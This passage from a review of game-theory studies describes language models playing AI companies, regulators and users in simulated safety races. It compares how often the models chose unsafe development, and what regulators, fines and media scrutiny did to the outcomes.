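| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the group grew. GPT-5.4-nano was much less safe in the larger races than in its two-player races, but the theory explains little of the change. In the theory, going from two companies to three removes a safe equilibrium only at 60%. GPT-5.4-nano's unsafe play rose most there, by 35 percentage points, but it also rose by 27 points at 10% and by 26 points at 90%. The comparison is rough because the larger races came from separate runs with longer instructions and different payoffs.

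GPT-5-nano showed some sign of acting less safely when it fell behind. It was unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% of the time when it was last. When it was instructed to seek risk, the order reversed, and it was unsafe 63% of the time as a leader and 50% of the time in last place. Pham and colleagues suggest that the reversal occurs because unsafe companies become leaders, a difficulty that also arises in the human data. Position made almost no difference to how often GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe.

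Adding a third player had a clearer effect in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), where language models played rival states deciding whether to attack. It raised the probability of war by 16 percentage points. Letting the states exchange messages made war less likely. The companies in the two race experiments could not communicate, so players who can may be able to agree on more restraint than those experiments found.

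### Simulations with a regulator

Neither race experiment includes a regulator or a safety standard. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) simulates regulation in a different game, in which language models play a user, a developer and a regulator. The user decides whether to adopt an AI product, the developer decides whether to follow safety rules, and the regulator decides whether to enforce them.

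A sale earns the developer 4, and safety costs it 0.5. If the regulator enforces the rules, an unsafe developer that makes a sale pays a fine of 1.5. If users always adopt the product, the developer therefore earns more by following the rules when the chance of enforcement is above one in three.

The regulator also earns 4 when users adopt the product, plus a reward for catching an unsafe developer. If the developer is safe, the regulator pays for enforcement and gains nothing from it, the same problem that bounties cause in Bova and colleagues' model of auditors. The problem can disappear if users adopt the product only when the regulator enforces the rules. With a safe developer, the regulator then earns 3.5 by enforcing if enforcement costs 0.5, and nothing if it doesn't enforce. If enforcement costs 5, the regulator would lose 1 by enforcing, so it still has no reason to do so.

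Buscemi and colleagues tested this conditional trust with GPT-4o and Mistral Large, and the two models reacted in opposite ways. In single-round games, GPT-4o agents became more trusting and more likely to follow and enforce the rules, even when enforcement was expensive. Mistral Large agents mostly ended up with no adoption, compliance or enforcement, even when enforcement was cheap. Over ten rounds, compliance and enforcement declined among GPT-4o agents, but fell early and then recovered among Mistral Large agents.

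These results conflict, so a regulator could not draw a conclusion about conditional trust from them. They are more useful as a warning to companies and governments that a language model's advice on regulation could depend on which model they ask. The game also has only one developer, so it can't show whether enforcement slows a race.

Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add commentators who investigate either developers or regulators. If they investigate developers accurately and users follow their advice, an unsafe developer sells nothing, so safety is profitable even without a regulator. If their advice is no better than chance and nobody enforces the rules, safety brings no extra sales and the developer has no reason to pay for it. Balabanova and colleagues conclude that the media can act as a form of soft regulation, provided that good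 reporting benefits commentators more than it costs them. Such regulation works only for dangers that would stop a customer from buying.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) comes closer to a market with competing AI companies. Its simulated regulator watches the companies' market shares and safety incidents, and can order audits. But the audits were advisory in every reported run, and the companies' instructions did not mention the regulator's actions, so the paper does not test a binding standard either.

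The race used in the experiment with people would be a simple place to test a minimum safety standard. If a rule required both players to always choose safe development, each would expect 59 points at every level of risk. If the rule bound only one player, the unregulated player could win a nine-round race with a single unsafe choice. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, the unregulated player would expect about 99 points and the regulated player about 9. In theory, then, a one-sided rule would be very unfair but not very dangerous. But if the unregulated player chose unsafe development as often as people did in the experiment, its risk of a setback at the same maximum risk would be about 50%, five times the risk it needed to take to win.
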